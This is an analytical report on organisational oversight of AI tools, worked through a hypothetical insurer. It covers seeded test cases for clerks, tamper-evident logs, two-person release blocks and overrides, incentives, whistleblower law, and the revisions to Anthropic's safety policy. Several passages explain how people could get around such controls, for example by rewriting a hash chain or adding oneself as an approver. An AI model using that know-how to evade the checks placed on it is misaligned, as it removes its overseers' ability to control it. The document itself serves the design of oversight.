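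It already rechecks 200 claims a month, but the tool's recommendation is wrong in only about eight of them, so the independent reviewer would need more than a year to see how the clerks handled 100 errors. With seeded cases, she can find out in three months. She takes 100 old claims on which the tool was wrong and experienced staff have agreed the right decision, changes the names and dates, and adds them to the clerks' queue. The payment software must recognise these claims so that no money or refusal letter goes out. The seeded cases add less than 1% to the clerks' work.

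Suppose the clerks catch 60 of the 100. The best estimate of their catch rate is then 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result. Even 70% is below the 75% needed to meet the board's limit. At a 60% catch rate, 800 wrong recommendations a year would get through (plausibly 600 to 1,000), compared with 500 at 75%.

If the clerks had caught 12 of only 20 seeded cases, the estimate would still be 60%, but the interval would run from about 40% to 80%, and the insurer couldn't tell whether they were meeting the limit. For the same reason, the insurer shouldn't use the test to rank five clerks who each saw 20 of the cases.

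A clerk could catch all 100 errors by overruling everything, so the reviewer should also recheck a sample of real overrules. If the clerks catch 60% of errors but wrongly overrule 2% of the tool's 48,000 good recommendations, they add 960 wrong decisions to the 800 errors they miss. The total of 1,760 is only slightly fewer than the 2,000 wrong decisions the insurer would make without them.

Overseers' behaviour can change after a good test result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. The insurer should repeat the test, perhaps twice a year and after any large change to the tool or the clerks' workload.

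### When seeded cases mislead

A seeded case is a poor test if it is easier than a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% either contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unrealistic scenario. An example from interviews for the same research was a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The screeners found at least one of these faults in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those of bags and suitcases.

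The researchers think the system still serves its purpose, because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. But some screeners recognise fakes, which could inflate their hit rates. They might also start searching for signs of a fake instead of for weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for baggage screeners of up to 95%, compared with 12% for projected threats at the European airport. These figures come from different screeners and tests, so easy seeded cases may explain little of the gap. Still, a high score on seeded cases isn't enough to show that people would catch a real threat.

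The clerks might recognise planted claims by an odd policy number or a garage that keeps appearing. The reviewer can test for this by showing them a mixture of planted and real claims afterwards and asking which were planted. If they guess much better than chance, their catch rate probably overstates how well they check real claims. A harder problem is that she can only plant kinds of error that somebody has already found. She should add new kinds whenever the monthly recheck turns them up, but planted claims can't test for those that everyone has overlooked.

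Clerks may also resent the test as a trap, especially if they learn about it from a disciplinary letter. The insurer should tell them in advance that it plants claims and how it will use the results, without saying which claims are planted. It should also show them the right answer soon after they handle each planted claim. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe performance feedback as integral to job motivation, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted more of it.

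Clerks would be right to resent the tests if managers used the results only to blame them for conditions the managers had created. The same 100 cases can also test the effect of those conditions. Suppose the reviewer randomly assigns each clerk either 42 or 100 claims a day, and plants 50 of the cases on each kind of day. The clerks catch 38 on the lighter days and 22 on the heavier ones, for the same total of 60. If workload made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 1,000 tests, so the head of claims should reduce the workload before she disciplines anyone.

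## What should be recorded, and what do records prove?

Planting false claims tells the insurer something only if its payment software stores every decision, along with the clerk who made it and her workload that day. Other duties depend on other records. The insurer needs seven kinds:

| Record | Duty it supports | Who writes it, and when | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Giving every tool an owner | System owner, before first use and after each change | Independent reviewer, internal auditor |
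| Model documentation | Using the tool within its limits | Vendor or developer, with each version | System owner, clerks, reviewer |
| Risk register | Choosing which risks to reduce | System owner, when the tool, its data or its use changes | Head of claims, board |
| Decision record | Approving or refusing a use | Head of claims, on the day she decides | Everyone bound by its conditions, auditor |
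| Exception register | Keeping departures from the rules few and temporary | Whoever grants the exception, before it takes effect | Reviewer, every month |
| Activity log | Checking claims, and supervising the checks | Software, at each action | System owner after an alert, reviewer when sampling |
| Incident report | Repairing a fault and preventing another | Whoever finds the fault, the same day; the system owner adds the cause later | Head of claims, vendor, and the board if it is serious |

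An inventory helps an organisation see risks that its tools share. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess models both individually and together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions. If three of the insurer's tools use one vendor's model, a bad update could break all three at once.

A risk register lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious it is, and who is dealing with it. An exception register can show a pattern that no single exception would. If the head of claims has waived the fairness limit nine times in a year, either the limit is wrong or nobody takes it seriously.

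The activity log matters more for generative AI than for older software because the same claim may get a different recommendation next month. COSO suggests logging the prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, settings and plug-ins for important uses, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. For incidents, it recommends logging the problem, its cause, the correction and the results of follow-up tests.

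### A complete decision record

The head of claims approved automatic payment of some small claims after the independent reviewer found a flaw in the system owner's test. Her record of that decision might look like this, with names in place of the job titles:

- Question: May the current version of the claims tool pay claims under €300 without a clerk's check when it recommends paying them in full?
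- Evidence seen: In the system owner's test, the tool agreed with clerks on 98% of 1,000 past claims. In the reviewer's test, it wrongly recommended full payment for three of 300 claims with an itemised invoice and 27 of 200 without one. Nobody has tested whether the software reliably recognises an invoice.
- Dissent: The reviewer wanted to test 1,000 more invoiced claims first, because the true error rate could be nearly 3%. The head of claims replied that six months of wrong payments at that rate would cost little more than €20,000, and that each monthly recheck would have about a one-in-three chance of stopping them.
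- Decision: Approved for claims with an itemised invoice, about 7,200 a year. Refused for the other 4,800.
- Expected result: About 72 wrong payments a year.
- Conditions: Before launch, the developer tests whether the software recognises invoices, and the reviewer accepts the result. Each month the reviewer rechecks 100 automatic payments. If more than three are wrong, the system owner switches the payments off. A vendor update or a new type of customer requires a new review.
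- Expiry date: 31 August, six months after the decision.
- Owner: The system owner.
- Signed: Head of claims, 1 March, 16:10.

Because the dissent is recorded, the head of claims cannot later say that nobody warned her. The expected result is easy to leave out, but recording it lets the reviewer compare it with the actual number of wrong payments in August.

### What a record can prove

Suppose wrong payments surge in June and the board asks who knew about the risk. If the record has been protected from tampering, it proves that someone using the head of claims' account approved the payments at 16:10 on 1 March, with the reviewer's figures attached. If the account requires a fingerprint or a security key, that person was almost certainly the head of claims. The record doesn't prove that she read the figures or answered the reviewer well. The surge doesn't prove that she judged badly either,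 since a sensible decision can have a bad outcome.

Logs are better evidence of neglect than of care. A clerk who approved a claim four seconds after opening it can't have compared the invoice with the price list, but one who had the claim open for ten minutes may have been checking it or doing something else.

A missing entry is evidence that something wasn't done only if the software would have recorded it. If a supervisor phones a clerk and tells her to reverse a refusal, the log will look as if the clerk changed her own mind. Entries may also be missing because they were deleted. If the insurer kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months, the internal auditor, who comes once a year, would find half the year's logs gone.

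Even a complete entry can leave out how a person judged an AI system's output. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) studied the lists of AI uses that US agencies must publish. The entries often named who could review or correct a system's output, but rarely explained how that person weighed the output against other evidence. Agencies reported having established operator training for fewer than one in five high-impact uses.

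### Protecting records from later changes

A time stamp should come from a server whose clock the writer can't set, because anyone can backdate a file on their own computer. An incident report should give both the time the fault occurred and the time somebody reported it, so that readers can see any delay.

A version history keeps every earlier text, with the author, time and reason for each change. To show that nobody has altered a stored version, software can compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing one comma produces a different hash. In a log, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must recompute every later hash to hide the change. An administrator who controls the whole log could do that, so the insurer should send the latest hash each day to someone outside the claims and IT departments,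 such as the internal auditor. A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, though its contents could have been false from the start.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) used hashes to track the safety frameworks of 12 frontier developers and found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text under the same web address or version label. Two people who downloaded one of these files on different days could therefore have copies containing different promises.

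Zhu also checked whether developers' own accounts of their revisions identified what had changed. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes clearly enough for a reader to know which commitment had changed and in which direction. They missed 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Under a more lenient standard that accepted any mention of the commitment or its general type, they missed 30% of all material changes. An AI model did the first round of coding and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

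A marked-up copy showing every edit avoids most of this problem. Anthropic publishes one for revisions of its main safety policy. In the revision that Zhu traced in full, the markup showed all five material changes, but the written summaries left out two. California's law requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but not a list of the changes. The insurer should keep both the justification and a list of the changes, since a good reason for one change can distract readers from the others.

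The 2024 federal inventory gave its entries no identifying numbers, and 704 entries in the 2025 inventory lacked them too, so Das and colleagues had to match many uses by title and description. Of 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the "high-impact" category in 2025, which exempted them from reporting impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. Most of these entries gave no reason for the change, or only a template sentence, so the public can't tell whether the agencies were right. Giving each tool a permanent number and requiring a reason for each reclassification would take very little effort.

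### How complete are published records?

Most studies that measure the completeness of records cover model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for, how its developer trained and tested it, and where it fails. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) counted 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 15% had one on evaluation.

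Two recent studies of the same website used different methods. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to turn public information about each model it covered into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the model's components and origins.

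| Study | Models covered | Has the form | Has the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 74,970, in October 2022 | 43% have a card | 17% of cards have a section on limitations |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded, in January 2026 | 99.6% have a card | 75% have safety-specific fields |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | 99.99% have a description | 0.2% have a meaningful description, and 17% list technical limitations |

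The three studies covered different models and counted different things, so their figures don't show a trend. In all three, though, the form was more common than the content. Chae and colleagues add that safety sections often consist of warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model or when it failed.

The lowest figures may partly reflect the software that Erfan and colleagues used, which found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. *Learning From the Best* (2026), whose researchers read 18 popular cards themselves, found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60% of 100 cards covered uses outside a model's scope. A program that looks for a particular field can miss the same information in an ordinary paragraph. An organisation that uses software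 to score its records should have someone read a few of the lowest-scoring records before reprimanding the people who wrote them.

Disclosure can also get worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell to about 40 from 58 a year earlier. The indicators had changed and companies had been added, so much of the fall may not reflect less disclosure. But some of it does. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't do so in 2025.

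An average can also hide which agencies account for a change. Agencies left fewer required answers blank as the federal inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. But on four questions that Das and colleagues could compare between 2024 and 2025, one agency supplied 89% of the answers that newly appeared, and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared.

### The burden, and whether anyone reads the records

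COSO sums up its aim as "traceability, not paperwork". Records should show what staff evaluated, who approved it and when it changed. The level of detail should be proportionate to the stakes, and keeping the records should not remove the efficiency that justified using AI.

The insurer's costs depend mostly on what it asks people to write by hand. If each clerk spent two minutes explaining every decision in writing, she would manage 35 claims a day instead of 42, and the insurer would need almost one more clerk. Software can log the time, the tool's version and the documents she opened without slowing her down. A decision record like the one above might take two hours, but the head of claims would write only a few a year. Liang and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to write each detailed model card, so cards for 20 tools would take about 13 hours, plus updates.

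That time is well spent only if people read the result, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then compared their weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the 16 models in one batch rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. The cards made no clear difference for the other 26 models, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its documentation discussed governance. Downloads are also a poor measure of whether people read the documentation. Better evidence would be a user who read about a model's limits and chose a different model.

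Inside an organisation, readership is easier to measure because most document systems record who opens each file. If nobody has opened the risk register since the last annual review, a reminder to read it probably won't help for long. The head of claims could instead refuse to approve any change unless the request lists the risks in the register that the change would affect. If no decision would depend on a record and no law requires it, the insurer should stop keeping it.

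### Documents that AI drafts

Completeness is a weaker sign of effort now that a language model can write a full page on limitations in seconds. When a person had to write that page, it was some evidence that they had thought about the subject.

Automated writing can be useful. In the study by Liang and colleagues, 639 model cards had an environmental section, and about 85% of these contained text generated by model-building tools. The researchers welcomed this because the tools tracked carbon emissions that developers might otherwise have ignored. COSO likewise expects generative AI to make practical some documentation that would otherwise take too long.

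The danger is greater when the software has no measurement to report. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. If an AI tool is used to fill those gaps but nobody tested the model on older policyholders, the tool can only leave that section blank or write something plausible. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) presents a tool that drafts descriptions of AI systems for regulators' testing schemes. Its developers haven't yet evaluated the drafts systematically, and they warn that subtle inconsistencies may go unnoticed if users skip the correction step. Busy users are likely to skip it, for the same reasons that clerks approve claims unread.

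Length is little help in judging a generated document. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) compared 48 reports from eight tools that ask a company questions and then list its duties. Average report length ranged from 46 words for one tool to 1,023 for another. Only four of the tools' reports covered the company's role under the Act, such as provider or deployer, although many of its duties depend on that role.

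The insurer could let AI collect facts for a decision record, such as version numbers, dates and test results, with a link to the source of each. The reviewer should write her own dissent, and the head of claims should write her own answer to it. Before approving anything important, the head of claims can ask the system owner to explain its main weakness without looking at the document. Clerks shouldn't use the claims tool to draft their reasons for agreeing with it, because the log would then contain the tool's opinion twice.

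AI may be more useful for reading records than for writing them. Zhu's model helped trace 710 commitments through successive versions of long policies, a job few people would do by hand. Wan and colleagues found that AI agents improved their search for companies' disclosures, though the team still reviewed every item the agents found. At the insurer, a model could compare each month's activity log with the conditions in every decision record and list possible breaches. The reviewer would check each one, along with a few of the records the model had passed, in case it had missed a breach.

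## What makes people carry out a duty that costs them something?

Suppose the independent reviewer's June recheck finds five wrong payments in 100. The decision record says the system owner must switch off automatic payments if more than three are wrong. Switching them off would send about 600 claims a month back to the clerks, or 100 hours of work, and she would miss the claim-closing target that €3,000 of her pay depends on. If she waits, July's sample may look better, and policyholders who were overpaid won't complain.

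She knows what she has to do and has the authority to do it. But it would cost her €3,000 and lead to an argument with the head of claims, and so far nothing happens to her if she doesn't do it.

### Rewards for launching products

Ethics work has conflicted with product deadlines at technology companies for years. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Interviewees described coworkers who were generally friendly and willing to help until a suggestion threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, so ethics staff sometimes had to ask for a share of a project's budget to examine that project. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were hardest to make.

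The companies measured success by figures such as revenue and monthly users. One intern had to look for proof that a platform would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, and he found none while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Another man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw nothing that would protect him.

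This study is now partly out of date, and its sample is small. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. But newer fieldwork describes much the same incentives. One product manager in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) found it "really scary" that everyone was launching AI products without audits or tracking, but wanted a promotion and couldn't get one without launching something. Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) also described workplaces that put speed and measurable results ahead of ethical reflection.

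*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. The researchers found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and the work had become more routine, but staff still lacked training and support from their organisations. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so there is a lot of evidence about the obstacles staff report but very little about which remedies work.

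### How hard is the duty to skip?

The remedies differ in how much effort or risk it takes to avoid the duty. This table starts with the hardest to avoid:

| Mechanism | How someone could skip the duty | What the mechanism can't ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical block | Use an override that leaves a record, or tamper with the software | That approvers read what they approve |
| Rule requiring a signature | Go ahead and hope nobody asks to see it | That anyone notices |
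| Pay, discipline or personal liability | Decide that the gain is worth the risk | That people report their own mistakes |
| Training, time and a channel for concerns | Do nothing | That anyone uses them |

The mechanisms at the bottom don't compel anyone, but the others depend on them. For example, a block that stays in place until the reviewer approves achieves little if she has no time to review.

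### A release block, step by step

The insurer could build a block into the software that installs new versions of its claims tool. It would work like this:

1. The developer submits a new version. The release software packages the code, prompts, settings and price list together and computes a hash of the package.
2. The software runs the fairness test and the set of 500 past claims, and attaches the results. If the version fails, the software shows the developer which test it failed and how to request an exception.
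3. The independent reviewer and the head of claims each approve that hash with their own security key. The software rejects approvals from anyone who wrote part of the version.
4. The software installs the version only if both approvals match the hash and neither has expired.
5. The payment software repeats this check before it acts on a recommendation. If a developer has installed an unapproved version by some other route, every claim goes to the clerks.

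The second step matters because people resent a refusal that leaves them no way forward. The product manager who feared unaudited launches also warned that stopping people without telling them how to proceed would be a disaster for the company. The insurer's hash can't cover the underlying model if the vendor runs it on its own servers, so the insurer has to rely on the nightly test to catch any change.

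An expiry date is much more effective when software enforces it. The approval for automatic payments ends on 31 August, but without a software block the payments would continue in September until somebody noticed. The block stops them unless the head of claims renews the approval, so neglecting the renewal leads to more checking.

The same software could solve the system owner's problem in June. When the reviewer enters five wrong payments, the software switches off automatic payments, so nobody has to volunteer to lose €3,000. The reviewer then comes under pressure instead. If she finds four wrong payments, she could keep automatic payments running by changing her mind about one doubtful case, so the software should record every change to her findings.

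Developers can use similar blocks to protect an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy the model. Anthropic's public history of its safety policy includes security plans from October 2024, under which nobody would have permanent high-level access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026). An employee who needed access would confirm their identity with a hardware device, give a reason and get an employee's approval. They would then receive temporary access with as few permissions as possible.

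Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, though it said many of its planned security measures were already in place. In May 2025, the month it first activated this level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Requiring two people makes casual misuse harder, but Anthropic didn't promise in its policy that its security would stop a skilled and determined employee.

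### Emergency overrides

Suppose the tool starts rejecting every claim with a certain kind of invoice at six on a Friday evening. A developer has a fix, but the head of claims is on a plane. The insurer needs an override that people can use quickly but not without others finding out.

The developer on call and the system owner could authorise a fix by each using their own key and writing down the reason. The software would install the fix and immediately alert the reviewer and the head of claims. Unless both had approved it within 72 hours, the software would stop acting on the tool's recommendations. Switching the tool off, or going back to a version with a current approval, should need only one person, so that the block doesn't delay the safest response.

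On the next working day, the reviewer checks whether there was a real emergency, whether the fix changed anything else, and whether the normal process could have handled it. She also counts overrides. Two in 40 releases would be unremarkable, but 15 would mean the override had become the normal process. If most of the 15 came after a request had waited more than a week, the insurer should hire another reviewer before it disciplines any developers.

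If one administrator can edit the list of approvers alone, he can get around the block by adding himself and approving anything. Changes to the list should therefore also need two people, and the internal auditor should receive a copy of each change.

### Pay and discipline

Organisations can use software to stop a payment, but they rely more on consequences for duties that software can't enforce, such as a manager's duty to tell the board that her project is failing.

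If the system owner ignores the limit on wrong payments, she keeps her €3,000. Suppose the chance of anyone finding out is one in five. A penalty would have to exceed €15,000 before she could expect to lose money by ignoring the limit, and few employers could impose one that large. If the reviewer's findings went straight to the board, so that discovery was almost certain, a penalty of just over €3,000 would be enough. People don't calculate this precisely, but better detection may achieve more than harsher punishment. The insurer could also adjust her target whenever she switches the tool off, so that doing her duty costs her nothing.

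Rewarding oversight is harder than ceasing to penalise it. An objective such as "fewer than five incidents a quarter" would be a mistake, because the system owner reports the incidents herself and could meet the target by reporting fewer. The insurer could instead use the activity log to assess how quickly she acted on each alert. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had heard that everything would change if the chief executive could be persuaded to adopt an ethics measure as a top company goal. But when ethics staff offered engineers tools for measuring fairness, some engineers just asked what score they had to reach.

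Punishment can make people hide problems. Suppose a clerk realises that she approved 12 claims this month without opening the photographs, and there is a 55% chance that the reviewer's monthly sample will contain none of them. If admitting the mistake means a formal warning, she may well keep quiet, and the insurer won't recheck the claims. The insurer would do better to promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report within a day, and to treat concealment as misconduct. The promise shouldn't cover recklessness, or a clerk could skip the photographs every week and avoid discipline by reporting it each time.

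Interviews can show that staff blame their bonuses, but not what they would do if the insurer changed those bonuses. The insurer could find out by adjusting the bonus target for some teams first and comparing how quickly they and the other teams act on alerts.

### Personal liability

The law can hold people liable for neglect even when no one inside the company is likely to discipline them. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, which include many large American companies, have a duty of oversight named after the 1996 Caremark case. Under the test the state's Supreme Court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or set one up and consciously failed to monitor it. Shareholders who sue rarely win, because they must show bad faith and not just poor judgement.

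Shareholders can get a court to hear a claim that directors failed in their duty of oversight. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak in which three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for being told about food safety problems. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a lower Delaware court held that executives also have a duty of oversight.

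The Caremark duty gives directors a good reason to put a dangerous product on the board's agenda and keep minutes, but much less reason to ask difficult questions, because even a mediocre oversight system satisfies it. Insurance further weakens the threat of liability. When Boeing's directors settled a claim about their oversight of aircraft safety for $237.5 million in 2021, insurers paid.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016, requires each senior manager to have a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can act against a manager personally if the bank breaks a rule in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration in 2018 that left customers unable to use their accounts. The regulator found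 that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main IT supplier properly. A bank executive who relies on an AI vendor's assurances could face the same criticism.

Most firms the Authority surveyed for its 2020 evaluation of the regime thought it had improved behaviour. This is encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey measured only their opinions. A manager can also protect herself by collecting documents that make her steps look reasonable, which leaves her less time for the work the documents describe.

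### Training and time

An hour's course on AI principles for all the insurer's staff wouldn't teach the system owner how to switch off the tool. She should rehearse the shutdown while someone times her. Clerks should practise on past claims that include the tool's typical mistakes, and see the right answers afterwards. Managers should practise responding to a junior colleague who thinks a launch should wait. Deng and colleagues found a persistent lack of methods adapted to particular products and ways of working, and a general course won't provide them.

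Time for oversight is only protected if somebody else gives up some of the reviewer's usual work. Suppose the insurer borrows a reviewer from its IT department for 30 hours, but her manager still expects a full month's IT work. She will probably review the tool in the evenings or rush it. The insurer should reduce her other work by 30 hours and book her at the start of the project. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had better experiences when they joined during the design stage, while their suggestions could still shape the product.

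Anthropic has recently done this on a larger scale. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including several senior leaders. The first group moved indefinitely, not just until the next launch. But Ali and colleagues also found that reorganisations broke up relationships that ethics staff relied on. The number of people moved also doesn't show how much they will achieve.

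### Raising a concern

A clerk who thinks the head of claims is hiding a problem needs a way to report it to someone outside the department, such as the internal auditor, who must reply by a fixed date. She should also be able to report anonymously, and nobody should try to find out who sent the report. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 over his attempt to identify the author of an anonymous letter.

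California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI developers from retaliation for whistleblowing. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that they may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over them at the company, or authorised investigators. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the information they report reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Employers must give staff written notice of these rights every year, and staff must acknowledge it.

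Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, an employee can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the act. An employee who wins a lawsuit over a violation of the protections can recover legal fees.

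SB 53's whistleblower protection has a high threshold. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents get the specific protection for reporting these risks, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An engineer on another team who finds the same evidence may have to rely on other laws. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, although contractors may do some of the testing.

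LawAI still considers the law a major advance, because staff can now report a large developer for making materially misleading statements about its safety framework or for not following it. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that companies improve their internal reporting channels when regulators take whistleblowing seriously. If they are right, the law could help people who never contact the attorney general.

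Some developers go further in their own policies. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules and preventing retaliation. It lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, a sensible addition because someone who is unsure may not want to start by accusing a colleague.

Staff may not trust the internal channels they have. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources described a widening gap between AI's power and human control. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anthropic replied that it might slow or hold back releases even at a cost, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. The sources may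 have gone to a journalist because internal channels had failed, or to add public pressure to a debate that was already going well.

### What binds the organisation itself?

Staff can report a developer for breaking its own safety framework only if the framework contains commitments, and the developer decides what those are. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the framework in February 2026.

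Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It couldn't tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

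Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge had also given Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a danger threshold, because crossing one could require very costly safeguards or a pause. The clerk with 12 unread claims has the same incentive to stay silent.

Critics saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many outsiders now expected some effort from Anthropic but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. Anthropic's defenders can point out that the pledge was never absolute, since its second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. An Anthropic employee emphasises this exception in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression of a firm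 commitment. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

The exception made the pledge weaker than many people believed, but the pledge still mattered because Anthropic could use the exception only by claiming that a competitor was behaving that way. Now it can continue without making that claim. Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred honesty to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also note that the rewrite didn't lower any existing safeguards.

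Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, and the filters took real work. The company dropped the pledge when it expected the next safeguards to cost much more. A voluntary promise may therefore be most useful for making an organisation do things it can afford but would otherwise postpone.

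The new policy relies more on publicity. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished one goal, an automated method for finding ways around its filters, almost three months early. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, so the arrangement depends less on self-assessment. But the policy keeps changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months.

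On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy didn't require. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares closed almost 16% higher that day. Other news may have affected the price, but a company's shares don't always fall when it acts cautiously.

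Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down without a pledge, but also how much less it will do alone than it wants everyone to do. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, according to Nolan.

An organisation can make its promises harder to drop. The insurer's board could require 90 days' public notice before it relaxes the limit on wrong decisions, and rule that a relaxed limit never applies to a tool already under review. The board could still repeal both rules, so a firmer commitment would require putting the limit in a contract that customers or a regulator could enforce. For frontier developers, Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Without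 such a law, Anthropic itself will decide in January whether it has made enough progress to end its delay.

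## How should an organisation choose among mechanisms?

The insurer now has more mechanisms to choose from than it can afford. It could hire clerks, limit their workload, block payments in software, recheck decisions or change how it pays people. Buying a little of everything would waste money, because some mechanisms catch mistakes that others already catch. For each failure that worries it, the insurer can work through six steps:

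1. Name the failure precisely enough that someone could count it.
2. List the points at which someone could stop it, from earliest to latest.
3. At each point, find a person with the knowledge and authority to act.
4. Select a mechanism that deals with the reason this person might not act.
5. Estimate what the mechanism will cost and how many failures will still get past it.
6. Decide how to test it, and what result would make the insurer replace it.

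Suppose the independent reviewer looks again at the 40 planted errors that the clerks missed and finds that 35 involved paying to repair parts that looked undamaged in the photographs. If she describes the problem as "the clerks approve repairs to parts that look undamaged", she can count how often it happens every month. Simply calling the clerks careless would not help in choosing a remedy.

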